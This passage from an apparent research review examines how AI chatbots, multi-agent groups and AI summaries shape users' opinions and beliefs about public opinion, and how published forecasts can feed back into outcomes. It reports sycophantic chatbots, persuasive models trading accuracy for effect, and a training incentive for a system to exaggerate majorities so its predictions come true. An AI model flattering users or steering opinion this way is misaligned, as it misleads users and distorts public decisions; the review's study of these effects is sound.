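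The German experiment changed people's beliefs about others' views too little to show whether those beliefs influence their own opinions. In the American experiment with random poll figures, each extra point of reported support raised people's own support by about 0.14 points. At that rate, a 3-point increase in believed support would raise people's own support by about 0.4 points out of 100, or 0.02 on a five-point scale. This estimate is rough, since a point of reported support is not the same as a point of believed support. The German experiment could not have detected such a small effect. It is much better evidence that showing people real poll results once won't noticeably change their minds.

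The experiment also found that the page made people less accurate about a policy it didn't mention, a ban on new petrol and diesel cars. The typical respondent already overestimated support for the ban, guessing 33% when 28% of the control group agreed with it. Two weeks later, people who had seen the page guessed 2.3 points higher than people who had not. They had apparently generalised from popular climate policies to an unpopular one. A user who reads a true figure about one policy could likewise overestimate support for another.

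### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Whether people underestimate how many others share a view depends heavily on the question. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, asked 3,653 people in 11 countries what share of their country's population believed that humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. People guessed too low in every country, by an average of 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and as many as 20.8 in Brazil. In Germany, about 70% of respondents guessed too low.

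That seems to conflict with Barnfield and colleagues, who found that Germans typically overestimated support for both a carbon tax and the car ban. But the belief that Geiger and colleagues asked about was much more common. About 83% of Germans held it, while only 41% of Barnfield and colleagues' control group agreed with the carbon tax and 28% with the car ban.

*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Tiede, Maur and Betsch, offers an explanation that fits most of these results. In five experiments with 5,081 participants, people underestimated how many others held common pro-climate views and overestimated how many did rare things, such as donating money or engaging politically. The researchers argue that the ordinary way people estimate proportions can produce both errors. Someone who is unsure of a percentage sensibly guesses nearer the middle, which is too low for a large majority and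 too high for a small minority. Correcting the errors had some effect on how willing people said they were to donate but none on what they actually gave, which is a reason for caution about the American donation result.

An underestimate is therefore weak evidence that people feel alone in their views. In the American survey, the average guess for the 79% figure was 61%, still a clear majority. Someone who guessed 61% already knew that most Americans wanted people to act, so an assistant could have corrected them only by giving the number, not by saying "most people agree." The story of the silent street applies to people who wrongly think they are in the minority, and there are fewer of them than the headline errors suggest.

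### People who had guessed too high

Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, found that people gave less after learning that a cause was less popular than they had thought, but found no increase in giving among people who learned that it was more popular.

In a March 2024 study, 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans guessed what share of registered voters supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the revenue used to cut other taxes. The true figure was 66%. The average guess was about 61%, and 56% of participants guessed too low. Half of the participants then saw the true figure next to their own guess. Their answers to a second, similar question closed about 87% of the gap between their first guess and the truth.

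Participants then divided $10 between themselves and the Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for climate policies including a carbon tax. Seeing the figure made no difference to donations among those who had guessed too low. Those who had guessed correctly or too high gave about $0.60 less than the $2.69 given by similar people in the control group, a fall of more than a fifth. The two groups' responses differed by a little over two standard errors, so the difference is probably not chance, but it is one result from one experiment. Across all participants, the average donation was $1.97 with the correction and $2.19 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. Stated support for climate policies did not change.

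Donations were lower among people who learned that the tax was less popular than they had thought. Galdikiene and colleagues call this a boomerang effect, and a campaigner would see it that way. For an assistant that is only trying to inform people, it is not obviously a failure, because some of these participants may have been giving on the basis of their mistaken belief. It is harder to explain why people who learned that the tax had more support than they had thought didn't give more. The researchers suggest that keeping money is psychologically easier than giving it up, and that people don't want to pay for a public good when others won't.

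Andre and colleagues found no such decrease. Galdikiene and colleagues think the difference may be that "fighting global warming" is an abstract goal, while a carbon tax makes people think about costs. The recipients also differed. One was a charity that offsets emissions, and the other was a political lobby. A Spanish study of carbon taxes, which Galdikiene and colleagues compare with their own, also found little average effect on support. The people who did change their answers often became less supportive, especially if they had started as supporters.

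There is weak evidence of the same pattern in Germany. Among the third of respondents whose guesses of a policy's popularity were highest, the published estimates imply that those who saw the page supported the aviation tax, carbon tax and car ban slightly less than the control group did, by 0.13 to 0.16 scale points. But two weeks later, their beliefs about others' support were no lower than the control group's, so it is unclear whether a correction caused the difference.

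### Learning that most people or most experts disagree

Many people in these experiments already held the view the researchers told them was popular, so there were few left to persuade. Telling people that most others disagree with them is a harder test of whether they treat agreement as evidence.

In *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (2025), Oktar and Lombrozo describe such a test with 1,250 American participants and 96 controversies in science, morality, politics and religion. Participants learned from real polls how many people disagreed with them. On average, the figure was about 25 percentage points higher than they had assumed. Some errors were much larger. According to the study's supplementary materials, participants who held that killing a person can never be justified guessed that 30% of Americans did not share that view, but the poll figure was 86%.

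About 85% of participants said they did not question their view after learning the true figure, and about 75% did not change their belief at all. The researchers propose four reasons for this. People may think that those who disagree are ignorant or biased, regard the question as subjective or unknowable, expect bad consequences from changing their mind, or fail to think the information through. Some of these are quite reasonable, since a poll is poor evidence about a question such as whether killing can be justified.

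Experts' agreement should be better evidence on factual questions. In the meta-analyses that Oktar and Lombrozo cite, telling people about a scientific consensus shifted their beliefs by about 0.1 to 0.3 SD, or 2 to 6 points on the 100-point scale in their earlier example. If only a quarter of people changed their minds, as in the study of controversies, those people would have to move by an average of 8 to 24 points to produce that shift. This is only an illustration, because the two findings come from different studies. People who see scientists as competent and trustworthy change their beliefs more, as you would expect if they are learning rather than conforming.

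These results support a limited version of the claim that people's beliefs about others' views change their own. Some people treat others' agreement as evidence, particularly when the others are experts, but most keep their view even after learning they were very wrong about what others think. An assistant that corrects a user's picture of public opinion is therefore unlikely to change the user's own opinion.

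### Speaking more freely

A defender of these corrections can reply that they don't need to change private opinion, because the quiet supporters on the street already favour the congestion charge. If learning the truth gets a few of them to say so, their neighbours will hear it and correct their own estimates of support, and the silence may end without anyone changing their mind about the charge. In *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, Geiger makes this argument about the climate, saying that silence leads people to think others don't care, which keeps more people silent.

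The argument is plausible, but the evidence that a correction makes people speak is weak. In the 11-country experiment, everyone saw a reminder of their own guess, and half also saw the true figure for their country. Among people who believed in human-caused climate change, seeing the true figure raised willingness to express an opinion to strangers by 0.05 SD, with a 90% credible interval from −0.02 to 0.11. It had no effect on their willingness to change how they lived; the data favoured no effect over some effect by about 218 to 1.

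Galdikiene and colleagues measured willingness to talk by asking participants for the smallest payment they would accept to discuss climate policy for five minutes on video with someone from their own party. People who had seen the true level of support asked for $13.15 on average, compared with $14.20 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. It was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for donations, and seeing the true level of support may itself have affected those donations.

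Republicans who had seen the figure asked for about $4 less than other Republicans, while Democrats asked for slightly more. The drop among Republicans was similar for supporters and opponents of the tax, so it did not come only from hidden supporters who now felt free to speak. The researchers also selected one pair of willing participants for a real meeting, but neither attended.

These experiments did not measure whether people spoke up more in their daily lives, which the argument depends on. Even a very small increase could matter if each person who speaks encourages others, but this has not been tested.

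A correction could also silence people. Geiger and colleagues note that climate sceptics may become less willing to discuss climate change when they learn they are in the minority, but they had too few sceptics to test this. An assistant that reports 60% support for the congestion charge will reach residents on both sides. Quiet supporters might then speak more freely, while opponents might say less.

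## Experiments on AI systems that convey agreement or summarise opinion

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied an assistant's majority report while keeping the rest of the answer the same. None appears to have given one group a figure from an assistant and another group the same figure from a pollster. Any estimate of how an assistant's majority report affects users therefore relies on the poll experiments and a handful of AI experiments that each resemble the real case in some respect.

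These experiments suggest that people change their answers more when several AI agents agree, and that a one-sided AI summary can shift attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A conversation with a chatbot may also slightly change what people think others would choose. In almost all of these experiments, though, the AI system also gave reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from apparent agreement.

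### A chatbot instructed to show that others agree

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the closest randomised test. In three experiments, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 UK adults on political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The "norms" instruction was to show that other people agree with the position. Others were to tell stories, put the issue in moral terms, or provide facts and evidence, and a basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible.

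Conversations under the basic instruction moved people's agreement with a political statement by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The instruction to provide facts and evidence added another 2.3 points. No other instruction, including the norms instruction, added more than 1.4 points. Telling a model to stress that others agreed therefore had little, if any, extra effect when the model was already trying to persuade people.

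This still differs from reporting majority opinion. The researchers randomised the model's instruction, not the exact words it said to users, and a model that followed the instruction could mix claims about popularity with ordinary arguments over a conversation averaging nine minutes. A model with the basic instruction could also cite popular support. The claims did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers measured people's own agreement with each statement, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone's perception of public opinion changed.

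Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the instructions they compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If a poll figure had the typical effect of such a claim, adding "60% of residents support it" to a long argument for the congestion charge would barely make it more persuasive. However, this estimate comes from comparing whole strategies, so it may not apply to any particular sentence.

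Two other results affect how far the poll experiments apply to chatbots. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. Many of the poll experiments showed people a sentence or a page and measured their opinions immediately, so a majority report in a conversation might have a larger or longer-lasting effect than those experiments suggest. But the GPT-4o conversations were full of arguments, and a majority figure given without arguments may gain nothing from being in a conversation.

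Other researchers have used similar designs. *DeliberationBench* (2026) covers proposals that members of the public had discussed in Deliberative Polls, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers actions such as signing a petition. Tests of majority reports could usefully measure actions too.

### Three agents and one person

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested how agreement among AI agents affects people's opinions. They recruited 127 people in the UK and the US and put each in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Participants first rated a statement from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100. The agents then posted four rounds of messages, and participants gave both ratings again after each round.

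The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions.

- Majority (41 people). All three agents opposed the participant in every round.
- Minority (43 people). One agent opposed the participant and the other two took the participant's side throughout.
- Gradual spread (43 people). The first two rounds were the same as in the minority condition. One of the supportive agents then switched sides in the third round, and the other switched in the fourth.

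Each participant did this twice, once with a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and once with a statement about values or preferences, such as "Customers must always leave a tip at restaurants". The agents' positions depended on the participant's first answer. If a participant in the majority condition was initially right about koalas, all three agents argued for the wrong answer.

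People in the majority condition changed their answers to factual statements the most. Their average change was 0.68 SD larger than in the gradual-spread condition after the first round, and 1.04 SD larger after the fourth. The difference from the minority condition was reliable only after the third and fourth rounds, at 0.67 and 0.75 SD. On value statements, the three conditions did not differ at any point. Overall, people changed their answers by an average of about 11 points on value statements, compared with 24 points on factual statements.

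Informational influence would produce this pattern, because agreement among three agents might be evidence about koalas but not about what a participant thinks is right.

The factual result is weaker than it looks, though, because these figures count change in either direction. A move of 20 points towards the agents and a move of 20 points away from them both count as 20. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the conditions did not differ reliably in any round, for either kind of statement. The averages did lean the expected way. Across both kinds of statement, people in the majority condition moved about 4 points further against their starting position than the average for all three conditions, a difference just short of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a unanimous group of agents changes people's answers to factual questions, but only weak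 evidence that it moves them towards the group's view.

The evidence that a majority works faster also has a problem. For the first two rounds, people in the minority and gradual-spread conditions were in the same situation, with one agent against them and two on their side. After those rounds, the majority condition differed reliably from gradual spread but not from minority. Any gap between the minority and gradual-spread groups at that stage must be chance, so the early effect of facing a unanimous majority is probably smaller than 0.68 SD. The differences between conditions also didn't measurably change in size from round to round.

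The experiment also did not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of arguments. Three opposing agents post more opposing messages than one does, so a participant might have changed an answer because the agents agreed or because one of the messages was convincing. The experiment also had no group that talked to a single agent or to none.

In *Multi-Agents Are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss social issues with either one agent or several, while holding the content of the conversation constant. People who talked to several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. Lee and Lee report that the effect was strongest with three agents, and note that conformity in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on human groups also peaked with a majority of three.

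Because the arguments stayed the same, Song and colleagues' result is the best evidence so far that agreement among AI agents has an effect of its own. Lee and Lee's flat result on value statements does not necessarily conflict with it, even though social issues usually involve values, because Song and colleagues compared several agents with one, while Lee and Lee compared different line-ups of three. Lee and Lee's groups were also small, with about 42 people in each. An experiment with groups that size will often miss a difference of less than about 0.6 SD, and most effects of reported majorities in the poll experiments were much smaller than that.

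### What participants made of the agents

Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a short companion paper, covers what participants wrote afterwards. Some moved towards the agents' answer, some went back and forth, and some became more confident in their original answer, often after checking the agents' claims.

When the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, participants often suspected them of coordinating and reported reactance. In settings with a lone dissenter, some people dismissed the two agents on their side as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. In the gradual-spread condition, growing agreement made some participants more confident, but others became suspicious when an agent switched sides without explaining why.

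People are not very good at explaining why they changed their minds, so these accounts are weak evidence about causes, but they do fit the results. If a unanimous group persuades some people and annoys others, individual answers will move a lot while the average moves much less, which is roughly what happened with the factual statements.

The participants who suspected coordination were right. All three agents ran on the same model, and the researchers' instructions determined which side each one took. The agents' agreement was no evidence about koalas, because they would have agreed on the opposite answer if the participant had started on the other side.

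Agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence, even when nobody has told them what to say, because their answers are far from independent. The copies learned from the same training data and tend to make the same mistakes.

Nor are the copies residents of the city. A hundred of them could favour the congestion charge while most residents opposed it.

Real residents also differ from the agents in these experiments because they drive on the roads in question and a user may care about their approval. That could make "60% of residents support it" more persuasive than three agents that agree. It could also be less persuasive, since the residents aren't in the chat arguing their case.

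### Guesses about what other people chose

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and favour their existing views, but they also measured second-order beliefs. They recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either went straight to the decision, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one whose instructions made it more sycophantic. Everyone did some tasks under each of these three conditions, in random order. After each decision, they guessed what share of other participants had chosen above a threshold, such as sending more than $1.50. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy on one randomly chosen guess.

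The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. The researchers also asked 249 experts what a sycophantic chatbot would do to people who leaned in opposite directions, and 82% expected it to push their decisions further apart.

The table shows the change in the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, in standard deviations, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means the gap narrowed. The adjusted rows account for differences between participants and between tasks.

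| | Gap without a chatbot | Change with ordinary chatbot | Change with more sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1.03 | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Decisions, adjusted | 1.09 | −0.21 (−0.28 to −0.14) | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.04) |
| Guesses about others | 0.55 | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Guesses about others, adjusted | 0.57 | −0.11 (−0.19 to −0.03) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) |

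The ordinary chatbot brought decisions closer together, contrary to what most of the experts expected. It probably brought guesses about other people closer together too, but by less, and this result is clear only in the adjusted analysis. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap in decisions or the gap in guesses.

Even without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions disagreed about what others would do. For example, those who leaned towards sending more money would tend to think that more people sent a lot. This looks like the false consensus effect.

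Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants saw the ordinary chatbot as informative about other people's choices. This may be right, but a simpler explanation is that participants assumed others would decide as they did. They guessed others' choices after making their own, so a conversation that changed their decision would also change their guess, even if the chatbot never mentioned other people.

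A rough calculation shows that projection could explain the whole narrowing of the gap in guesses. Without a chatbot, the gap in guesses was a little over half the size of the gap in decisions. If projection accounts for all of the gap in guesses, narrowing the gap in decisions by 0.21 or 0.22 SD should narrow the gap in guesses by about 0.11 SD. That is almost exactly the adjusted result, and more than the unadjusted one.

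The chatbots did sometimes talk about other people. In one task, three players who couldn't communicate each decided how much to pay into a shared fund. One participant told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been less than generous in the past. The chatbot replied that this experience was a valuable guide, and the participant then contributed nothing. But the researchers did not randomise remarks like this, so we can't tell from the experiment how they affected people's guesses.

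In this experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot didn't widen the gap in guesses, even though it was instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The adjusted interval makes it unlikely that the gap grew by more than about 0.07 SD. This is mildly reassuring, because a flattering assistant could tell supporters of the congestion charge that most people support it and tell opponents that most people don't, so that each side overestimated how popular its own view was. However, most of the tasks were games or financial choices, and users may care much more about having the public on their side in a political dispute.

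Two groups' guesses can also move closer together without becoming more accurate. For an assistant that reports what most people think, the accuracy of users' beliefs about others would matter more than whether those beliefs converge.

### One-sided summaries of search results

An assistant can make one side look dominant without giving a figure, by choosing what to include in a summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such choices on 2,004 American adults in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. Each person looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had twelve results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral.

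About a fifth of participants saw only the search results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o had written from those results. The summary covered either the benefits or the harms, and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

Attitudes averaged 3.43 on a six-point scale without a summary, 3.81 with a summary of benefits (about 0.25 SD higher) and 3.05 with a summary of harms (about 0.27 SD lower). Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do (by 0.21 SD) and which policies they supported (by 0.23 SD), but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, although the difference was clear only for summaries of harms.

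The summaries added no facts to the page. People who saw one got some of the same information a second time, with the other side left out. An assistant that summarises 400 comments on the congestion charge could have a similar effect if it mostly described the objections, whether or not it said how many people had made them. (Whether AI summaries represent reviews and comments accurately is a separate question.)

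People who saw a summary of benefits ended up about 0.5 SD more favourable than people who saw a summary of harms. In the American experiment with random poll figures, raising reported support from 20% to 80% had about half that effect. The comparison is only rough because the topics and outcomes differed, but it suggests that an assistant's selection of arguments can matter at least as much as the majority it reports.

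None of the summaries gave the share of people, experts or search results on each side, but some of the wording hinted at agreement. The summary of fluoridation's benefits began by saying that it "is recognized for its significant role in promoting dental health", and the summary of the harms of genetically modified food mentioned concerns among consumers and researchers. The fluoridation summary also said that the practice reduces tooth decay by about 25%. Readers who became more favourable may have been persuaded by that figure or by the impression that most sources were in favour. Everyone who saw the summary saw both the figure and the wording, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

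### Slant and flattery on ranked-choice voting

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI-supported search returned information that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, and whether its tone was neutral or highly flattering. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own.

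People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. Xu and colleagues similarly found that summaries of benefits had a larger effect on people who were less familiar with the topic. The result also fits the poll experiments, in which people without firm views changed their views the most.

The two experiments produced conflicting results on trust in AI. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people with more trust in AI were generally more responsive to the summaries. In the ranked-choice voting experiment, people with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to slanted information, while people who held "machine heuristic" beliefs (roughly, that machines are more objective or accurate than people) were more susceptible. One possible reason for the conflict is that "trust in AI" covers several different attitudes, but these two experiments can't show whether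 this is the explanation. Designers therefore can't assume that a majority report will most affect the users who trust an assistant most.

Like the search-summary experiment, this one doesn't isolate popularity. A slanted search result changes the arguments a user reads, and it may also change the user's impression of how many people accept them. Flattery differs because complimenting a user on a thoughtful question conveys nothing about what other voters think. Telling the user "Most people agree with you" could please them in the same way, but it is also a factual claim that may be false.

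The design would suit majority reports well because it varies two factors independently. Researchers could replace the flattery with a sentence about what most voters think, keep the arguments the same, and estimate the effect of that sentence separately.

### Answer boxes and GPT-3

*The Answer Bot Effect* (Epstein et al., 2022) is an older paper, mostly of historical interest. The researchers gave Americans answers that favoured one of two candidates for prime minister of Australia, either in a box above search results or from a simulated voice assistant. The answers produced large shifts in voting preferences. These shifts are probably much larger than they would be among voters with settled views, because the researchers deliberately chose an election in which participants would be undecided. The experiments did not separately test the effect of telling participants which candidate was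 more popular.

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2022) studied more than 3,000 people who talked to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, about climate change or Black Lives Matter. In *How GPT-3 Responds to Different Publics on Climate Change and Black Lives Matter*, they report that people who were initially least supportive of these causes had a worse experience of the conversation but moved furthest towards support. The researchers did not vary what GPT-3 said about public opinion, so the study can't show whether such statements contributed to the change.

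The table lists the experiments roughly in order of how closely they resemble a test of a majority report.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | What it can show about majority reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Instructions to a persuasive chatbot, including one to show that others agree | Agreement with political statements | Stressing agreement adds little to a chatbot that is already trying to persuade; no estimate for a single statement |
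| Song and colleagues | One agent or several, with the same content | Opinions and felt pressure | Agreement among AI agents can have an effect apart from arguments; nothing about human majorities |
| Lee and Lee | How many of three agents opposed the participant, and when | Opinions and confidence over four rounds | Unanimous agents unsettle answers to factual questions; direction of change unclear, and arguments varied too |
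| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one | Decisions and guesses about others' choices | A conversation can probably change second-order beliefs; the cause may be projection |
| Xu and colleagues | Presence, position and slant of an AI summary | Attitudes, intentions and policy support | Selective summaries shift attitudes; popularity and arguments not separated |
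| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Slant of information and flattery | Attitudes to ranked-choice voting | A design that could test majority reports; no separate estimate for popularity |
| Epstein and colleagues | Slant of answers in a box or from a voice assistant | Voting preferences | Single answers can sway undecided people; popularity not isolated |
| Chen and colleagues | Topic of a conversation with GPT-3 | Attitudes and experience of the conversation | Users can change their views despite disliking a conversation; nothing specific to majorities |

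## What changes when millions of people get the same report

A majority report that reaches many people can change the opinion it describes. If people respond about as much as they did in the poll experiments, the change is small. An accurate report stays accurate to within about one percentage point, and a badly wrong one moves opinion by two or three percentage points, which is not enough to make it true. People would have to respond roughly seven times as strongly for a majority to grow out of control.

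Nobody has measured this feedback for an AI assistant. This section relies on a theoretical argument about election forecasts, some arithmetic, and a simulation of AI-edited posts.

### How a published forecast can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. A forecaster could publish a forecast corrected for this reaction, but people would react to that too, and so on without end.

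Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a published price forecast can be correct even if people react to it. In a paper the same year, the social scientist Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts, which can produce bandwagon and underdog effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of Simon's argument that can be drawn inside a square.

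On a square graph, the horizontal axis shows every level of support a pollster could publish, from 0% to 100%, and the vertical axis shows the level of support that would follow. The two are equal along the diagonal. Because support can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, the line showing people's reactions starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication.

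Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Here it means a figure that is still right after everyone has heard it and reacted.

The proof assumes that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education that the theorem Simon used does not apply to discrete things like choices. This hardly matters in a city of a million people, where one person changing sides moves support by 0.0001 points. Jumps at a threshold are a more serious problem. Suppose support is 50.2%, an assistant can only say "most support it" or "most oppose it", and an underdog effect moves opinion half a point away from whichever side the assistant names. The first statement lowers support to 49.7% and the second raises it to 50.7%, so each becomes false once people hear it. "Residents are almost evenly split" would probably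 stay true.

The 1954 papers also proved less than some economists later assumed. In *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023) stress that the papers showed only that a correct public prediction was possible. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Simon's assumption seems reasonable for one percentage about one policy, except perhaps near 50%.

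### The congestion charge at 55%

Suppose that 55% of the city supports the congestion charge, residents believe that 50% do, and an assistant gives all of them a figure. In the American experiment with random poll figures, each extra point of reported support raised people's own support by 0.135 points. If we call this number the response, then:

support afterwards = 55 + 0.135 × (reported figure − 50)

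An accurate report of 55% raises support to about 55.7%, so the reported figure is 0.7 points too low once everyone has heard it. The figure that would still be accurate after everyone heard it is 50 + 5 ÷ (1 − 0.135), or about 55.8%. A false report of 70% raises support to about 57.7%, 2 points higher than the accurate report does but still 12 points below the reported figure. A fabricated poll could therefore affect a close vote.

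The table shows what would happen with stronger responses.

| Response | Support after an accurate report of 55% | Support after a false report of 70% | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 (average in the experiment) | 55.7% | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| 0.32 (people who started exactly undecided) | 56.6% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| 0.75 | 58.8% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 73% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 100% |

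At a response of 0.75, the false report comes exactly true, so a later poll would confirm it. At a response of 1, repeated accurate reports raise support for the charge until everyone supports it. The first report raises support to 60%, an accurate report of that raises it to 65%, and so on. The experiment gives no reason to expect anything like this, since even the undecided respondents had a response of only about a third.

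### What could make the effect larger or smaller

The formula makes four assumptions, any of which could be wrong: opinion changes linearly with the reported figure, people hear the report once, the effect doesn't fade, and people compare the figure with what they believed before.

Repetition is the most worrying factor. If residents heard "55%" ten times and reacted afresh each time, support would reach about 62%. That is unlikely, because they would already believe the figure after the first report, but the experiment did not test repetition. On the other hand, some of the effect would probably have worn off by polling day.

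The direction of the shift depends on what residents believed beforehand. Residents who thought 60% supported the charge would become 0.7 points less favourable after hearing the same accurate figure of 55%. If half the city believed 50% and half believed 60%, the average would not move. The size of the shift also depends on how many residents ask an assistant. If only a third do, the rise of 0.7 points shrinks to 0.2.

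The example also treats average support as if it were the share of people in favour, but that share can move more than the average. If answers follow a bell curve with an SD between 20 and 32.5 points and opinion is close to evenly split, one extra point of average support adds roughly 1.2 to 2 points to the share in favour. That would put the response at about 0.17 to 0.27, still far below 1.

A small effect can still decide a close vote. Suppose 49.5% of residents support the charge, but residents believe only 45% do. An accurate report raises support to 50.1%, and the charge passes. Without the report, it fails, partly because residents underestimate its popularity. On a new issue where most residents are undecided, the same report could raise support to nearly 51%.

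### When corrections don't settle down

In the congestion charge example, a pollster could find the fixed point by repeating the poll. Successive accurate reports would be 55%, 55.7% and then 55.8%. This works because opinion responds only slightly to the reported figure.

In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) corrected the philosopher Roger Buck, who had read their theorem as a claim about such a sequence. A fixed point can exist even when repeated corrections never reach it. Suppose the fixed point is 52%, and residents favour the underdog so strongly that each extra point of reported support lowers actual support by 1.5 points. A pollster who published 55% would then find support at 47.5%. Publishing 47.5% would move support to about 59%, and publishing that figure would move it to about 42%, with the error growing each time. A forecaster who knew how people reacted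 could have published 52% at the start and been correct.

Machine learning researchers have returned to this problem under the name "performative prediction", meaning prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model's predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

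Smaller corrections can help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a form of retraining that prevents large jumps between versions. The pollster with the contrary residents could do something similar by publishing the midpoint between the last published figure and the new poll result. The published figures would then be 55%, 51.3%, 52.2% and 52.0%.

A prediction can be stable without having the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With the congestion charge numbers, the stable prediction for their coin is the same 55.8%, but announcing 56.8% would slightly reduce the average squared error in guessing each resident's answer. Support would rise to only 55.9%, so the announced figure would be too high, but opinion would be slightly further from an even split, which would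 make each answer slightly easier to guess. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who rewarded an assistant for predicting users' opinions could create a small incentive to exaggerate majorities.

Most of this research concerns predictions about individuals, such as one borrower's risk of default. A report of majority opinion is closer to the older economic case, in which a single published number describes everyone.

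*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) also weakens Simon's assumption about jumps. It proves that a forecaster who may choose predictions partly at random can efficiently learn to make accurate predictions even if reactions jump. "Accurate" here means right on average, so that support averages 60% across the occasions when the forecast is 60%. Learning to do this takes many past forecasts and their results, and a city holding one referendum has few. The paper also shows that such predictions can match outcomes perfectly on average and still explain none of the variation between cases.

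A forecaster may also have several fixed points to choose from, meaning forecasts that would come true if published. If people mostly support causes they believe can win, a report of 30% support or 70% support could come true, depending on which was published. Checking the report's accuracy afterwards would not reveal that the forecaster had chosen between them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses training procedures that don't reward a system for preferring one fixed point to another. These procedures remove a motive for manipulation, but the system's prediction still affects what happens, and which fixed point it reaches depends on circumstances such as where training starts.

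### A simulation of AI-edited opinion

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of feedback, in which AI edits what people write to one another. It measures the bias in the editing but only simulates the effect on public opinion.

Nine language models from five families drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Automated classifiers scored how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic. All the models shifted the opinions expressed on at least some topics. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, made posts more favourable to five of the six topics in one dataset, including feminism and abortion, and less favourable to atheism.

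The researchers then put the Gemma model's measured shifts into a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. In each round, every user combined their original opinion with the opinions they saw from the people they followed. A fixed share of users had AI edit everything they posted. When that share was 60%, the average opinion on abortion moved up to 8.9 times as much as a single round of editing would have moved it.

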